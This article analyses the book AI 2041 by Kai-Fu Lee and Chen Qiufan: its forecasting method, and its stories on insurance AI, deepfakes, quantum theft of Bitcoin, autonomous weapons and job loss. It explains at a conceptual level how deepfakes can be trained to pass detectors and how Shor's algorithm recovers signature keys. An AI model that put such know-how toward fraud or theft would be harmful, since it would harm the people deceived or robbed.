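# AI 2041: Kai-Fu Lee and Chen Qiufan's stories and forecasts of artificial intelligence

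## What the book is and how its forecasts were made

*AI 2041: Ten Visions for Our Future* is a book about artificial intelligence (AI) by the computer scientist and investor Kai-Fu Lee and the science-fiction writer Chen Qiufan. It came out in September 2021 and consists of ten short stories, each followed by an essay. Chen wrote the stories in Chinese, and four translators put them into English. Lee wrote the essays and made the forecasts. He judged which technologies were likely to exist by 2041, and Chen imagined the people who would live with them.

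Lee earned his doctorate at Carnegie Mellon University, worked at Apple, SGI and Microsoft, and ran Google's business in China from 2005 to 2009. He then started Sinovation Ventures, a venture-capital firm in Beijing. Lee and Chen each wrote an introduction to *AI 2041*, and Lee uses his to explain why he trusts his own forecasts. He says he has learned from forty years in research and product development, and from managing $3 billion of technology investments, how long a technology takes to go from an academic paper to a widely used product. His career also gave him a financial stake in the industry whose future he was describing.

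Chen worked at technology companies for more than ten years, including Google, where he and Lee were colleagues. He wrote the novel *Waste Tide* and had won 12 Chinese Nebula Awards for his short stories, according to *Exploring Humanity's Many Possible AI Futures* (Robbins, 2021), a review in the magazine The World of Chinese. Chen had long called his work "science fiction realism", meaning fiction that takes readers out of everyday life for a while so that they can look at it critically.

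Lee opens every chapter with a short note on what the story is about and which technology to watch for. Chen's story comes next, and then Lee explains in an essay how the technology works, where it might lead and what could go wrong.

| Story | Place | Main technology |
|---|---|---|
| 1. The Golden Elephant | Mumbai | Deep learning, big data |
| 2. Gods Behind the Masks | Lagos | Computer vision, deepfakes |
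| 3. Twin Sparrows | South Korea | Language processing, AI tutors |
| 4. Contactless Love | Shanghai | AI in healthcare, robots |
| 5. My Haunting Idol | Tokyo | Virtual and augmented reality |
| 6. The Holy Driver | Sri Lanka, Shenzhen | Self-driving vehicles |
| 7. Quantum Genocide | Munich | Quantum computers, autonomous weapons |
| 8. The Job Savior | San Francisco | Automation of jobs |
| 9. Isle of Happiness | Qatar | Personal data, privacy technology |
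| 10. Dreaming of Plenitude | Australia | Abundant goods, new forms of money |

### From technology map to story

Lee calls the result "scientific fiction", meaning stories that use only technology he thinks likely to be feasible within 20 years. He complains that ordinary science fiction relies on impossible things. His examples, given in a short talk for the Next Big Idea Club that is also titled *AI 2041*, are time travel and self-conscious robots. The stories also leave out superintelligence, AI that far exceeds human ability in nearly every domain, because he judged that it would not arrive by 2041.

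Lee began with what he calls a technology map, on which he projected when each technology would mature, how long it would take to gather data and repeatedly improve the AI, and how easily a company could build a product with it in a given industry. He then added possible obstacles, such as regulation, and conflicts and dilemmas that looked promising for stories. Chen used the map to invent characters, settings and plots. Between these two steps, according to Chen, the team read recent research papers, talked to people in the industry, visited AI companies and joined a workshop at the World Economic Forum.

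The stories had to follow four rules: together they had to cover all the key aspects of AI, they had to progress roughly from basic technology to advanced, the first seven had to deal with different industries, and the settings had to range across the world. Chen varied the settings widely. *Gary K. Wolfe Reviews AI 2041*, written for the science-fiction magazine Locus, lists eleven countries and regions, and the Computer History Museum's *AI 2041* event page places three of the stories in San Francisco, Tokyo and Munich.

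The easy-to-hard order helps a reader who knows nothing about AI, since later essays can build on earlier ones, but it also makes the forecasts more likely to be wrong as the book goes on. The book applies the same standard of likelihood throughout, even though most of the technology in the first story existed in 2021 and the quantum computer in the seventh did not.

Lee says he and Chen wrote the last four stories as different possible pathways, to emphasize that the future is still open. The societies in them are therefore alternatives rather than parts of a single predicted world. Lee gives probabilities for the technologies, but not for the failed experiment with guaranteed income in "The Job Savior" or the currency based on community service in "Dreaming of Plenitude".

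Lee chose to look 20 years ahead because people overestimate what technologies can do in five years and underestimate what they can do in 20, as he argues in *How AI Will Completely Change the Way We Live* (Lee, 2021), an excerpt from the book in Time magazine. Chen cites a similar idea, known as Amara's law. Lee's forecasts mostly extend existing trends. He writes that AI researchers have about one trillion times more computing power than when he began forty years earlier, and that storing data has become 15 million times cheaper. These figures imply that computing power doubled about once a year and the price of storage halved about every 20 months. Another 20 years of yearly doublings would multiply computing power by about a million.

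Lee thinks that deep learning, the method behind most of the AI in the book, is unusually good at turning more computing power into better performance. In *How AI Will Advance In The Next Two Decades*, he told Noema magazine's editor, Gardels, that deep learning keeps improving as engineers add data and computing power, unlike electricity and the internet, which people either had or did not have. He was less sure that this approach alone would ever produce an AI that can do everything a person can.

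Lee says that he avoids speculating about fundamental breakthroughs, and that AI could change society profoundly with few or none of them, because it had reached less than 10 per cent of industries. This approach is cautious for some technologies, but it can also produce forecasts that are too slow. In a foreword for the 2024 paperback, written in the summer of 2023, Lee admits that he had not known how explosive the change would be. He traces it to a design for language models that a team at Google published in 2017, four years before his book. In the book, he even foresaw that a descendant of GPT-3, OpenAI's language model of 2020, might become a platform on which thousands of developers built applications, but he misjudged how fast the technology would advance.

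### "The Golden Elephant"

*The Golden Elephant* (Chen, 2021) puts the simplest of these technologies into a family apartment in Mumbai. Riya, whose daughter Nayana is in tenth grade, takes up a half-price festival offer from Ganesh Insurance, whose AI adjusts the family's policy and premium to the way they live. In return, Riya gives the insurer access to the whole family's data, and soon all their devices carry its apps, marked with a little golden elephant. One app finds bargains and another gives advice on living. Nayana discovers only later that the fortune-telling app she has been asking about a boy also belongs to the insurer.

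Much of what the elephant does is good for the family. The grandparents take their medicine on time. Nayana's father, who never listened to anyone, gives up smoking and stops weaving through traffic. Her eight-year-old brother does not understand premiums, but his relatives do, and they now worry about any sweets within his reach costing them money.

Then Nayana lets the insurer read her social-media account, hoping for help with Sahej, a new classmate, but the elephant gets in the way. When she opens his page or looks for a present for him, a notification distracts her or a page loads wrongly, and the premium creeps up. By the time she calls him, it has risen by 0.73 rupees, about one US cent at 2021 rates, and her mother has already threatened to confiscate her device. The small sum is a nice touch, because it shows that the family has learned to watch whether the premium rises or falls.

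Sahej explains that he comes from a Dalit family, the group that India's caste system placed at the bottom and that others called untouchable. The school keeps his surname hidden, and nobody has told the AI what a caste is. He says it doesn't need the definition because its users' histories are enough. He then gives Nayana the technical name for the elephant's behaviour, "objective function maximization."

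An objective function is the quantity that an AI system is trained to make as large, or as small, as possible. In deep learning, the system is a neural network with many layers, trained on large amounts of data. The network is a long calculation with many adjustable numbers, called weights. For example, it might take in a customer's record, transform it layer by layer, and output the expected cost of that customer's claims next year. At first the output is useless. The training program measures the error against the customer's actual cost and shifts every weight slightly in the direction that reduces the error. It repeats this over a very large number of records. In symbols, training looks for the weights *w* that minimize the average of *error*(*f*(*x*, *w*), *y*), where *x* is a record, *y* is the true cost and *f* is the network.

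An insurer could build something like the golden elephant by adding one more step. For each possible notification or price change, the system would predict the family's future cost and pick the option with the lowest figure. The calculation includes neither Nayana's happiness nor caste, but caste affects data that it does include, such as where people live, how ill they are and whom they marry. If families with ties across the caste line have cost more in the past, the network will predict higher costs for a family that forms a new one. Deleting the surname from the record does little to prevent this, because many other columns carry the same information.

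Sahej says that humans told the AI to make premiums as low as it can, but a system with that goal could simply charge everybody nothing. The story works better if the AI's real objective is to minimise the predicted cost of claims, and it adjusts premiums to change behaviour. Chen partly suggests this reading when Nayana reflects that healthy customers make for better profits.

According to a passage of the book reproduced in Goodreads' *AI 2041 Quotes*, deep learning needs a mass of relevant data, a narrow domain and a concrete objective function. Ganesh Insurance has all three, so the harm in the story does not come from a malfunction. Lee attributes it to the simplicity of the goal. A system that pursues a single aim ignores everything else, including harm to other people. Lee calls such side effects externalities, the economists' term for costs that fall on outsiders. His other main example,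 according to the blog tianpan.co's account of the essay, is social-media algorithms that feed bias and bad feeling because these keep people engaged.

According to a reader's summary at principus.si, Lee offers two remedies. Engineers could teach AI more complex objective functions, or they could make sure that an objective function is always beneficial, as the computer scientist Stuart Russell has suggested. Either way, someone still has to do the hard part, which is to decide how many rupees of premium a teenager's happiness is worth and write that down in a form a machine can calculate. The same difficulty comes up eight chapters later in "Isle of Happiness", where, as Wolfe points out, a magnate's project fails because happiness is hard to quantify.

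The story and essay fit together closely here because the plot depends on the technology's weakness. Without the single objective, nothing would keep Nayana and Sahej apart. In other chapters the connection is looser. Wolfe complains that "The Holy Driver" introduces an essay on the benefits of self-driving cars with a story in which a human driver takes over from the AI and foils a terrorist attack using ordinary car-chase manoeuvres.

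### What "more than 80 per cent likely" means

Lee required each technology in the book to have a more than 80 per cent chance of existing by 2041. Robbins counts over 70 innovations in the list accompanying the introduction. If there were exactly 70, each with exactly an 80 per cent chance, Lee should expect 56 to succeed and 14 to fail. If the outcomes were also independent, the number of successes would very probably be between 49 and 63. Since Lee's threshold is *more* than 80 per cent, 56 is the fewest successes he should expect.

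This claim applies to every item on the list, so it is stricter than saying that four forecasts in five will come true. Suppose that 50 of the 70 items had a 92 per cent chance of coming true and the other 20 had a 50 per cent chance. The expected total would again be 46 + 10 = 56, which is consistent with an overall success rate of 80 per cent, but Lee would have broken his rule 20 times. A count of successes in 2041 could not show whether he had followed the rule. Checking that would require looking at whether the failures clustered among items that a careful forecaster should have doubted in 2021.

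A story is also much less likely to come true than any one technology in it. If a plot needs ten independent technologies, each with an 80 per cent chance of existing, the chance that all ten exist is 0.8 to the tenth power, or about 11 per cent. Even at 90 per cent each, it is only about 35 per cent. This problem affects "The Golden Elephant" less than stories that combine several immature technologies, because so much of its equipment already existed.

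Independence is a poor assumption for this book, though. Nearly everything on Lee's map depends on deep learning, data and cheap computing, so the technologies will tend to arrive or stall together. If a single cause determined whether all ten arrived, the chance of getting them all would rise to 80 per cent. A case in between is more realistic. Suppose there is a 75 per cent chance that progress stays fast, giving each technology a 95 per cent chance of arriving, and a 25 per cent chance that it slows, giving each a 35 per cent chance. Each technology still has an 80 per cent chance overall, but the chance of getting all ten is about 45 per cent.

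The same correlation makes the list's total harder to predict. The expected total is still 56, but the actual total would probably be near 66 if AI advances quickly and near 25 if it advances slowly. A very good score in 2041 would therefore be weaker evidence of Lee's skill than it looked, because much of it would come from a single correct judgment about the pace of AI.

Nobody can score most of these forecasts yet, and some will be hard to score at any date. In the Time excerpt, Lee writes that AI will "eventually" know us better than we know ourselves, and that it will take over routine white-collar jobs completely "over time". The first forecast has no date or test. His forecast that self-driving cars will eventually prevent 90 per cent of traffic deaths has a number but no date. He was more exact when an interviewer pressed him. In *2041 envisioned*, an interview by the ITU, the United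 Nations agency for telecommunications, he said that AI would replace 30 to 40 per cent of jobs within 20 years and that augmented-reality glasses should arrive within ten. In *Twenty Years From Now*, Parsons (2021) reports that Lee said in a public conversation that he expected worker displacement to peak within five to 15 years. Even the jobs figure can't be checked without first deciding whether to subtract new jobs from the losses, which could change the result a great deal.

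"Coming to pass" is also vague about what has to happen. In *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a review for the research organisation RAND of forecasts of AI with human-level ability across most kinds of work, Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) distinguish the moment when a capability first exists from its wide use and from its measurable effect on society. They note that American factories first adopted electricity two to four decades before it raised their productivity. By contrast, ChatGPT had 100 million users within two months. Lee's technology map allows for the time between invention and product, but the 80 per cent label leaves unclear which of the three stages he means. Autonomous vehicles could be said to have arrived when one city has a self-driving taxi, or when the world has few road deaths.

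The RAND researchers also complain that forecasters of advanced AI have too few settled predictions to learn how far to trust their own confidence. Lee can partly answer this, because he had made forecasts before. He writes that by late 2021 the predictions in *AI Superpowers*, his 2018 book on AI in China and the United States, would largely have come true, but he gives no tally to support this.

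Sarma and colleagues think fiction can supplement surveys and trend lines, and that it may help most with breaks from a trend, which quantitative models handle badly. They point out that novelists wrote about cyberspace and the attention economy before either existed, but they do not count the many novels that got the future wrong, so this is thin evidence that fiction predicts well. Their argument also fits *AI 2041* poorly, because Lee's rules excluded such breaks. Chen's stories are better at imagining the consequences of a trend. In one, a girl's phone keeps warning her away from the street where a boy lives, which someone extending trends in insurance pricing to 2041 might not think of.

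## Deepfakes, quantum computing and autonomous weapons: two stories about misuse

In "Gods Behind the Masks" and "Quantum Genocide", unlike in "The Golden Elephant", where nobody means any harm, people set out to deceive, steal and kill, and the technology works as they intend. Lee therefore had to forecast defences against the technology as well as the technology itself.

### "Gods Behind the Masks"

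Amaka is a young video maker in Lagos who specialises in deepfakes, realistic recordings of people that AI has made or altered. As TechCrunch described the story in *AI luminary Kai-Fu Lee and sci-fi author Chen Qiufan predict the future* (2021), a client wants a video of a long-dead celebrity that will fool viewers, the hosting site's scanners and the government's face-recognition software. According to tianpan.co, the client is a front for Igbo Glory, a group representing one of Nigeria's ethnic communities. If Amaka refuses, the group will release a video of him kissing another man, which could send him to prison. That video is also fake, but people would be unlikely to believe Amaka's denial because he makes deepfakes for a living.

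Amaka works with a generative adversarial network (GAN), which consists of two neural networks. The generator turns random numbers into an image. The discriminator takes an image, which may be a real photograph or the generator's work, and outputs the probability that it is real. The training program first adjusts the discriminator's weights so that real photographs score higher and fakes lower. Then it holds the discriminator fixed, works out which changes to a fake would raise its score, and shifts the generator's weights in that direction. It repeats the two steps many thousands of times. In symbols, both networks train on the same quantity:

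average of log *D*(*x*) over real images + average of log(1 − *D*(*G*(*z*))) over fakes

Here *x* is a real image, *z* is the random input, *G* is the generator and *D* is the discriminator. Training adjusts the discriminator's weights to raise this quantity and the generator's weights to lower it. If the generator succeeds completely, its images are statistically identical to real ones, and the discriminator's best output is one half for every image.

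A detector on a video site is another discriminator. Someone with a copy of it can train a generator against it, and someone who can only upload videos and see which ones get through can do the same more slowly. The site's engineers then retrain the detector on the new fakes, and the cycle repeats. Lee said in his interview with the ITU that computing power decides who is ahead, but this is only partly right, because a detector's accuracy has a limit that more computing power cannot raise. Given equal numbers of real and fake recordings, the best possible detector is right with probability ½ + *V*/2, where *V* measures how far the two kinds differ statistically, from 0 (identical) to 1 (no overlap). If *V* is 0.1, the best detector is right 55 per cent of the time on any hardware.

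Lee expected that by 2041 making a convincing deepfake would be as easy as applying a photo filter, according to tianpan.co. His main defence was software that would detect deepfakes much as antivirus programs detect viruses, a prediction that getAbstract's summary of the book also highlights. He told the ITU that every website should have this software, but that some fakes would still get through and people would have to get used to it. False alarms are also a problem. If a scanner catches 99 per cent of fakes and wrongly flags 1 per cent of real videos, and one upload in 1,000 is fake, then out of 100,000 uploads it will flag 99 fakes and 999 real videos.

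Deepfake tools changed faster than Lee expected. *Generating and Detecting Deepfakes*, a February 2025 feature in Optics & Photonics News, still puts many of them into two categories, GANs and autoencoders. An autoencoder compresses a face into a short code and rebuilds the face from that code. To swap faces, an engineer trains one encoder with a separate decoder for each person, then feeds one person's code into the other's decoder. But the video generators that spread in 2025, such as OpenAI's Sora and Google's Veo, use diffusion. They start from random noise and remove it step by step, guided by a written description. The user needs none of Amaka's training, so the photo-filter forecast came true well before 2041.

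Detectors have also failed even when the faker has no special skill. Tech Policy Press' *Five things 2025 taught us about AI deception and detection* reports that many of them analyse faces, which makes them useless for explosions, fires and night-time operations, the scenes that matter most in a war. In one Bolivian case, analysts had to judge an alleged WhatsApp conversation involving the former president Evo Morales from a recording of it playing on another device. Re-recording can hide the small traces that a detector looks for, so a faker may need only a second phone, without the great technical ability that Chen's hero uses to beat the scanners.

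Lee's other idea was to authenticate pictures when they are taken. The camera computes a short digital fingerprint of the image and signs it with a secret key stored in the device. Anyone can check the signature, and changing a single pixel makes the check fail. Lee thought it would take 20 years to upgrade every camera and phone. Leica began selling a camera that signs its pictures in 2023, and Google added signing to its Pixel 10 phone in 2025. A missing signature will prove very little until nearly every device signs its pictures. Even then, a valid signature will show only that a camera took the picture, which could be a photo of a fake image on a screen.

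Both remedies also fail to stop fakes that nobody tries to hide. A political campaign that pays to show a deepfake of its opponent doesn't need to get it past a scanner, and few viewers will check an advertisement for a camera's signature. Stopping such advertisements would take a rule about what a campaign may publish.

### "Quantum Genocide"

Signed photographs are also vulnerable because a large quantum computer could forge their signatures. Cameras generally create these with the same kinds of cryptography that protect bank connections and Bitcoin. In "Quantum Genocide", hackers on a derelict fishing boat off Iceland try to break into the Bitcoin fortune of Satoshi Nakamoto, the currency's unidentified inventor, and discover that someone is hacking them. According to Tianpan.co, the villain is Marc Rousseau, a physicist who has lost people he loved to climate disasters. He uses a quantum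 computer to steal Bitcoin and pays for drones that kill the people he blames.

To spend bitcoins, their owner signs a transaction with a private key, a secret whole number *d* of up to 256 binary digits. The public key is a point *Q* on a curve. Software calculates *Q* = [*d*]*G* by adding together *d* copies of a fixed point *G*, using a special rule for adding points. This is quick, because the software can double *G* about 255 times and add up the results it needs. Working out *d* from *Q* is very slow on an ordinary computer, because the best general method has to compute roughly 2¹²⁸ points before two of them coincide.

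In 1994 the mathematician Peter Shor found a much faster method for quantum computers, which looks for a repeating pattern. A quantum computer can hold a superposition, a combination of many values at once, but reading it yields only one value, so trying every key at once would not help. Shor's algorithm prepares a superposition of pairs of numbers (*a*, *b*) and computes the point [*a*]*G* − [*b*]*Q* for all of them. Since *Q* is [*d*]*G*, where *d* is the secret key, this point equals [*a* − *bd*]*G*. Raising *b* by 1 and *a* by *d* leaves the point unchanged, so the pattern repeats with a step that contains *d*.

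The quantum Fourier transform then makes the possibilities interfere, so that nearly all the useless ones cancel. In the pairs (*j*, *k*) that remain, *jd* + *k* is a multiple of *r*, the number of points in the group. The machine reads out one pair, and an ordinary computer solves for *d*. In a toy group with *r* = 7 and *d* = 3, the pairs (2, 0), (5, 1) and (1, 2) all give the same point. The machine might read out *j* = 2 and *k* = 1, and the only key that makes 2*d* + 1 a multiple of 7 is 3.

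The machine is hard to build because qubits, the quantum version of bits, are error-prone. On the best superconducting devices, an operation on two qubits goes wrong about once in 1,000 times, according to Quantum Frontiers' *Quantum computing in the second quantum century* (2025). Breaking a Bitcoin key takes tens of millions of operations on more than a thousand qubits, so engineers have to combine hundreds of physical qubits into each reliable logical qubit. Lee gave an 80 per cent chance, the book's threshold for including a technology, that a machine with 4,000 logical qubits and over a million physical ones would exist by 2041, according to tianpan.co.

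Researchers now think a thief could do this with far fewer qubits. Gershteyn and Alber (2026), in *Quantum Horizon*, cite a 2017 estimate of about 2,330 logical qubits. Babbush, Zalcman and colleagues (2026), in *Securing Elliptic Curve Cryptocurrencies against Quantum Vulnerabilities*, a paper led by Google's quantum team, lowered the estimate to 1,200, running on fewer than 500,000 physical qubits. They withheld their circuits but published a cryptographic proof that they had them. The computer scientist Aaronson, in *More on whether useful quantum computing is "imminent"*, had warned that people making such estimates would eventually stop publishing them.

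*How Small Can a Single Shor Run Be?* (Guang, Xiong and colleagues, November 2026) starts from a newer design by Häner and colleagues that needs little more than half as many Toffoli gates, the operations that largely determine how long the attack takes. It splits the work into 102 shorter runs, each giving partial information about the key. This increases the total work but gives errors less time to build up in any one run.

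| Attack or machine | Logical qubits | Operations |
|---|---|---|
| Lee's forecast for 2041 | 4,000 | – |
| Babbush and colleagues, fewest qubits | 1,200 | 90 million Toffoli gates |
| Babbush and colleagues, fewest gates | 1,450 | 70 million Toffoli gates |
| Häner and colleagues | 1,457 | 39 million Toffoli gates |
| Guang and colleagues | 1,246 | 11.9 million Toffoli gates in each of 102 runs |
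| Best machines in mid-2026 | about 100 at most | – |
| IBM's Starling, planned for 2029 | 200 | 100 million gates |

The last row comes from IBM's *The future of computing is quantum-centric* (2026). Even if IBM keeps to its schedule, Starling will have about a sixth of the qubits a thief needs. Some estimates of the hardware needed are much lower. The start-up Oratomic suggested that 10,000 physical qubits made from neutral atoms could be enough, and Fenton (2026), in *How AI just dramatically sped up the quantum risk for Bitcoin*, credits AI with a key part in that result. But neutral-atom machines run hundreds of times more slowly than superconducting ones.

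Gershteyn and Alber put the chance of a machine that can break Bitcoin's signatures at about one in six by 2035, 30 per cent by 2040 and 60 per cent by 2050. Lee was far more confident of a machine roughly three times as large. Their figures depend heavily on how they combine surveys of experts, which point to about 2039, with hardware trends, which point to about 2052. The two also assume that the resources needed for an attack will halve only every 4 to 20 years, which looks slow after the drop in gate counts during 2026. Lee's forecast still seems too confident, though a theft by 2041 is more plausible than his 4,000-qubit machine.

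Chen picked a good target in Satoshi's coins. Most modern Bitcoin addresses show only a scrambled version of the public key until the owner first spends from them, but many of the oldest coins have had visible public keys from the start. A thief could spend months working out the private key for one of them. Stealing from a modern address means finding the private key after the owner announces a payment and before the network records it, which takes about ten minutes on average. Babbush and colleagues estimate that a fast quantum computer, with half the calculation done in advance, would need about nine minutes. Active owners can avoid both dangers by moving their coins to new kinds of signatures once Bitcoin supports them, but nobody can move the coins, possibly about 2.3 million, whose owners have died or lost their keys.

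A thief would not need the quantum computer in Lee's forecast if a person or an AI system discovered a fast way to work back from *Q* to *d* on an ordinary computer. Nobody has published such a method for curves like Bitcoin's, or proved that none exists. The signatures designed to resist quantum computers rest on different mathematical problems, so moving coins to them would help against this danger too.

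### Lee's case against autonomous weapons

By Lee's own figures, Rousseau hardly needs Satoshi's fortune. In *The Third Revolution in Warfare* (2021), an article for The Atlantic adapted from the book, Lee claims that an experienced hobbyist could spend less than $1,000 to build a drone that hunts down and kills a particular person. He says a swarm of 10,000, enough to destroy half a city, could theoretically cost as little as $10 million. The second figure is the first multiplied by 10,000, with nothing added for transport, launching or getting past defences. Lee also says that such a drone nearly killed Venezuela's president in 2018, but people flew the drones in that attack by remote control, whereas an autonomous weapon searches for, selects and attacks its target without a human decision.

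Lee thinks autonomous weapons threaten humanity more clearly than any other use of AI. He grants that they could spare soldiers' lives and help a responsible army avoid hitting civilians. But unlike a suicide bomber, a killer who uses them can attack without risking his own life, and someone who can program them to recognise faces could try to wipe out a whole group of people. A soldier can be held responsible for an unlawful killing, but when a machine picks the wrong target, its commander, manufacturer and programmer can blame one another. Lee fears this would let aggressors escape justice and make wars easier to start.

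Lee argues that the threat is existential because autonomous weapons could weaken deterrence. Nuclear powers hold back because they expect retaliation. A surprise attack by autonomous weapons might be untraceable, he argues, so the victim would not know whom to punish and the attacker would have little to fear. Countries would race to build the weapons, fighting would speed up, and a clash could escalate into nuclear war before anyone understood what had happened.

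This works much better for terrorists than for governments. A government will hold back if *p* × *C* is greater than *B*, where *p* is the chance that the victim identifies it, *C* is the harm it would suffer from retaliation and *B* is what it hopes to gain. If that harm would be 100 times the gain, a 2 per cent chance of being identified is enough to deter it. Rousseau has no country to lose, so *C* is small and the threat of retaliation does little to deter him. Large attacks are also harder to hide. One drone may leave few traces, but an army of them needs factories, vehicles and launch sites, and small drones cannot fly far. Lee quotes Stuart Russell's view that range, speed and payload will limit these weapons more than their AI will. The attacks that are easiest to hide are therefore too small to threaten humanity directly.

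They could still do so indirectly, if a government blamed the wrong country and retaliated with nuclear weapons. This is the most convincing version of Lee's argument, and it makes the handling of nuclear weapons at least as important as the price of drones. Paul Scharre, who led the Pentagon team that wrote the first US policy on autonomous weapons, is deeply concerned about automating nuclear command systems, according to Rodriguez's summary of a conversation with him. Those systems must always work when a leader gives the order and never without one. Scharre also told 80,000 Hours that war might become too fast for people to keep up with, though perhaps only after several decades.

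Scharre rejects the phrase "arms race" because AI takes up only about 1 per cent of the US defence budget. He sees a competition among armed forces to put the technology to use. Lee argues that the weapons are cheap, so the budget figure is weak evidence against him. A contest to adopt them first could also push each side to give up human control, however much it spends.

Lee considers three remedies and finds a serious problem with each. The first is to require a human decision before every killing. He objects that this gives up the speed that makes the weapons attractive, that armies could easily evade the rule, and that it protects people only if the person deciding has good judgment. Good judgment also takes time, and an officer who had to approve 1,000 targets in 24 hours would have about 86 seconds for each, hardly enough to check whether the intelligence is out of date. An army could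 follow the rule this way with very little human judgment behind each killing.

The second remedy is a ban. Lee thinks the bans on blinding lasers and on chemical and biological weapons have worked fairly well, but he notes that the United States, Britain and Russia all opposed a ban on autonomous weapons. Governments have discussed these weapons in Geneva since 2014 under a UN convention that works by consensus, so any of the three can block a treaty there. In 2023 the UN secretary-general, António Guterres, asked governments to agree on a treaty by 2026. Scharre also considers a total ban unlikely and prefers what he calls circuit breakers. Stock exchanges use the same term for rules that halt trading when prices fall too fast, which gives people time to find out what the machines are doing.

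Lee's third remedy is regulation, which requires defining autonomous weapons and finding a way to catch violators. He considers both extremely difficult in the short term. He wonders whether countries might agree in the distant future to fight only with robots, or only in software, but he does not explain why the losing side would accept the result.

Less than a month after the article appeared, Lee was gloomier. Parsons reports that Lee thought it was probably too late for a complete ban or for a rule that only humans may pull the trigger. Lee suggested legislation and hardware in the weapons to detect misuse, but feared that governments might act only after a catastrophe. Such hardware might restrain an army that buys from licensed manufacturers, but the hobbyist with $1,000 would leave it out.

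## Jobs and superintelligence: what Lee thought AI could not do

Lee considered autonomous weapons the clearest threat to humanity, but he called the economic upheaval from AI "the central issue of our time". He expected AI to replace about a third of the world's jobs by 2041 but to remain far short of superintelligence. Both forecasts depend on his view of how AI learns. In his recorded summary of the book for the Next Big Idea Club, he says that AI learns one problem at a time, from a huge amount of data. YouTube's software, for example, learns from all its users which video a person is likely to click on. A job is therefore easy to automate if it consists of one such problem repeated all day, and hard if it mixes many problems or if nobody has data for it.

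In the essay on "The Job Savior", Lee lists three things he expected AI to struggle with even in 2041. The first is creativity, which he takes to include strategic planning, common sense and thinking across fields. The second is empathy, and the third is dexterity, especially in places a robot has not seen before.

The idea that AI learns one problem at a time was already doubtful in 2021. GPT-3, which OpenAI had trained only to predict the next piece of a text, could also translate, answer questions and write simple programs. In his essay on language, Lee imagines a "GPT-23" that has read every word ever written and can answer almost anything. By February 2024 he had largely dropped the idea that AI learns one problem at a time. He told the Economic Club of New York that the need to retrain AI for every domain had plagued the field before generative AI (Lee, 2024).

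### "The Job Savior"

Jennifer Greenwood, whose father lost his job and his dignity to automation, joins Synchia, a San Francisco firm that finds new work for people displaced by AI. In the story, the United States has already tried a universal basic income, a regular payment to everyone whether or not they work. The government repealed the program after mass depression and drug addiction, according to *The Digital Age of Enlightenment*, Hernandez's hostile review of the book.

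In Lee and Chen's story, a rival firm, OmegaAlliance, then promises a new job to every worker. Jennifer discovers that these jobs exist only in virtual reality. For instance, people design buildings for a simulated colony on Mars. They earn a wage and feel useful, but nobody needs what they make.

The simulated jobs are a clever test of Lee's ideas about work. A wage for useless work is in effect a basic income that requires set hours. OmegaAlliance adds the sense of purpose that the government's payments lacked, but it doesn't tell the workers that their jobs are simulated. Hernandez takes these jobs to be Chen's own solution and finds them chilling. But Jennifer exposes them as a deception, and the story ends up favouring a compromise in which AI does the routine work and human specialists guide people into jobs that AI cannot do. This compromise only works if there are enough of those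 jobs.

### Which jobs would go, and when

Lee sorts jobs by how routine they are and how much contact with people they involve.

| | Little contact with people | Much contact with people |
|---|---|---|
| Routine | Telemarketers, insurance adjusters: AI takes over completely | Teachers: AI marks homework and runs drills, people mentor |
| Creative | Scientists: AI tools speed up their work | Senior executives: people do best |

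He expected manual workers to suffer too. Lee and Chen write that by 2041 warehouse pickers will have lost their jobs long ago, and many builders will have lost theirs because robots will make parts of houses in factories. According to Parsons, Lee said in October 2021 that 80 per cent of the AI companies his firm invested in mainly aimed to replace people.

In 2021, Lee predicted that job displacement would peak between 2026 and 2036. Unemployment would level off after 20 to 25 years, and many more interesting jobs would take 30 to 40 years to appear. The book's setting, 2041, is therefore about when unemployment would stop rising, at least a decade before the better jobs would arrive. In IEEE Spectrum's *Former Head of Google China Foresees an AI Crisis*, Lee said that people had adapted to earlier technologies over a century or more but would have only about a generation to adapt to AI.

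His estimates of the total have changed several times:

| Date of forecast | Share of the world's jobs | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| 2018 | About 50% "in danger" | 15, 20 or 30 years |
| 2019 | About 40% displaced | 2034 |
| 2021 | 30–40% replaced | 2041 |
| December 2026 | More than 40% | No new date |

If the losses were spread evenly, the 2019 forecast would mean losing 2.7 per cent of jobs a year, and the 2021 forecast only 1.5 to 2 per cent. Lee made this more cautious forecast roughly a year before ChatGPT appeared.

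### Basic income and the three Rs

Lee doubts that money can replace work, because people also get meaning from their jobs. He told IEEE Spectrum that if governments simply paid the unemployed, some would happily retire and some would learn a new trade, but many would learn the wrong one and lose their jobs again. He feared that large numbers of people would become depressed and that this would lead to suicide and drug abuse.

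The failed experiment in "The Job Savior" illustrates this fear but doesn't support it. Chen's characters lose their jobs and receive the payments in the same period, so their despair could come from losing the jobs, and they might have been worse off with no income. There is better evidence that people share Lee's preference. TIME (2026) reported a survey of more than 1,000 people in 60 countries, in which 52 per cent preferred a world with guaranteed jobs and 39 per cent one with guaranteed income. The survey averaged fewer than 20 people per country, though, and people's hypothetical preferences don't show how a payment would affect them.

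Lee's alternative is "relearn, recalibrate, and renaissance". Governments and companies would warn people in threatened jobs early and pay for them to learn skills that AI lacks. They would then redesign jobs so that AI does the routine part. A doctor, for example, would rely on AI for diagnosis and spend more time with patients. Finally, people freed from routine work would take up art, science and care, in a renaissance like the one that wealthy Italian cities once paid for. Lee's slogan replaces Silicon Valley's older three Rs (reduce working hours, retrain workers and redistribute wealth), which, according to SF Magazine, he had earlier dismissed as technical fixes.

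Lee does not reject redistribution altogether, but he objects to giving people only money. NAB Amplify quotes him as wanting a mixture of subsistence payments, training and help with a new beginning. He also thinks society should value volunteers who look after old people, even if they add nothing to the economy.

The weak point is "relearn", because Lee warned in 2021 that workers might train for a less routine job and then lose that one to the next advance in AI. Retraining helps only if someone can tell years ahead which skills will stay scarce. Lee's main example was an Amazon programme that pays for employees to study subjects such as aircraft maintenance, nursing and computer-aided design. Aircraft maintenance and nursing still look like reasonable choices in 2026, but computer-aided design is much riskier because designers work on a screen with digital data.

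### "Dreaming of Plenitude"

The book's last story, which Noema magazine printed as *Dreaming Of Plentitude* (Chen), is set in an Australia where clean energy costs almost nothing. Lee reasons that a product's price covers materials, energy and labour. Robots would remove most of the labour, and cheap energy would also lower the cost of extracting and processing materials. In his Time excerpt, Lee writes that most manufactured goods would then cost only slightly more than their materials.

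Many people are still out of work. After young people riot, the government introduces a Basic Life Card, a monthly allowance for food, housing, transport, health and some entertainment. It also introduces Moola, a score for voluntary work. A wristband records what volunteers and the people they help say to each other, and an AI turns the recording into points. The satisfaction of the person helped counts most. Employers can favour applicants with high scores.

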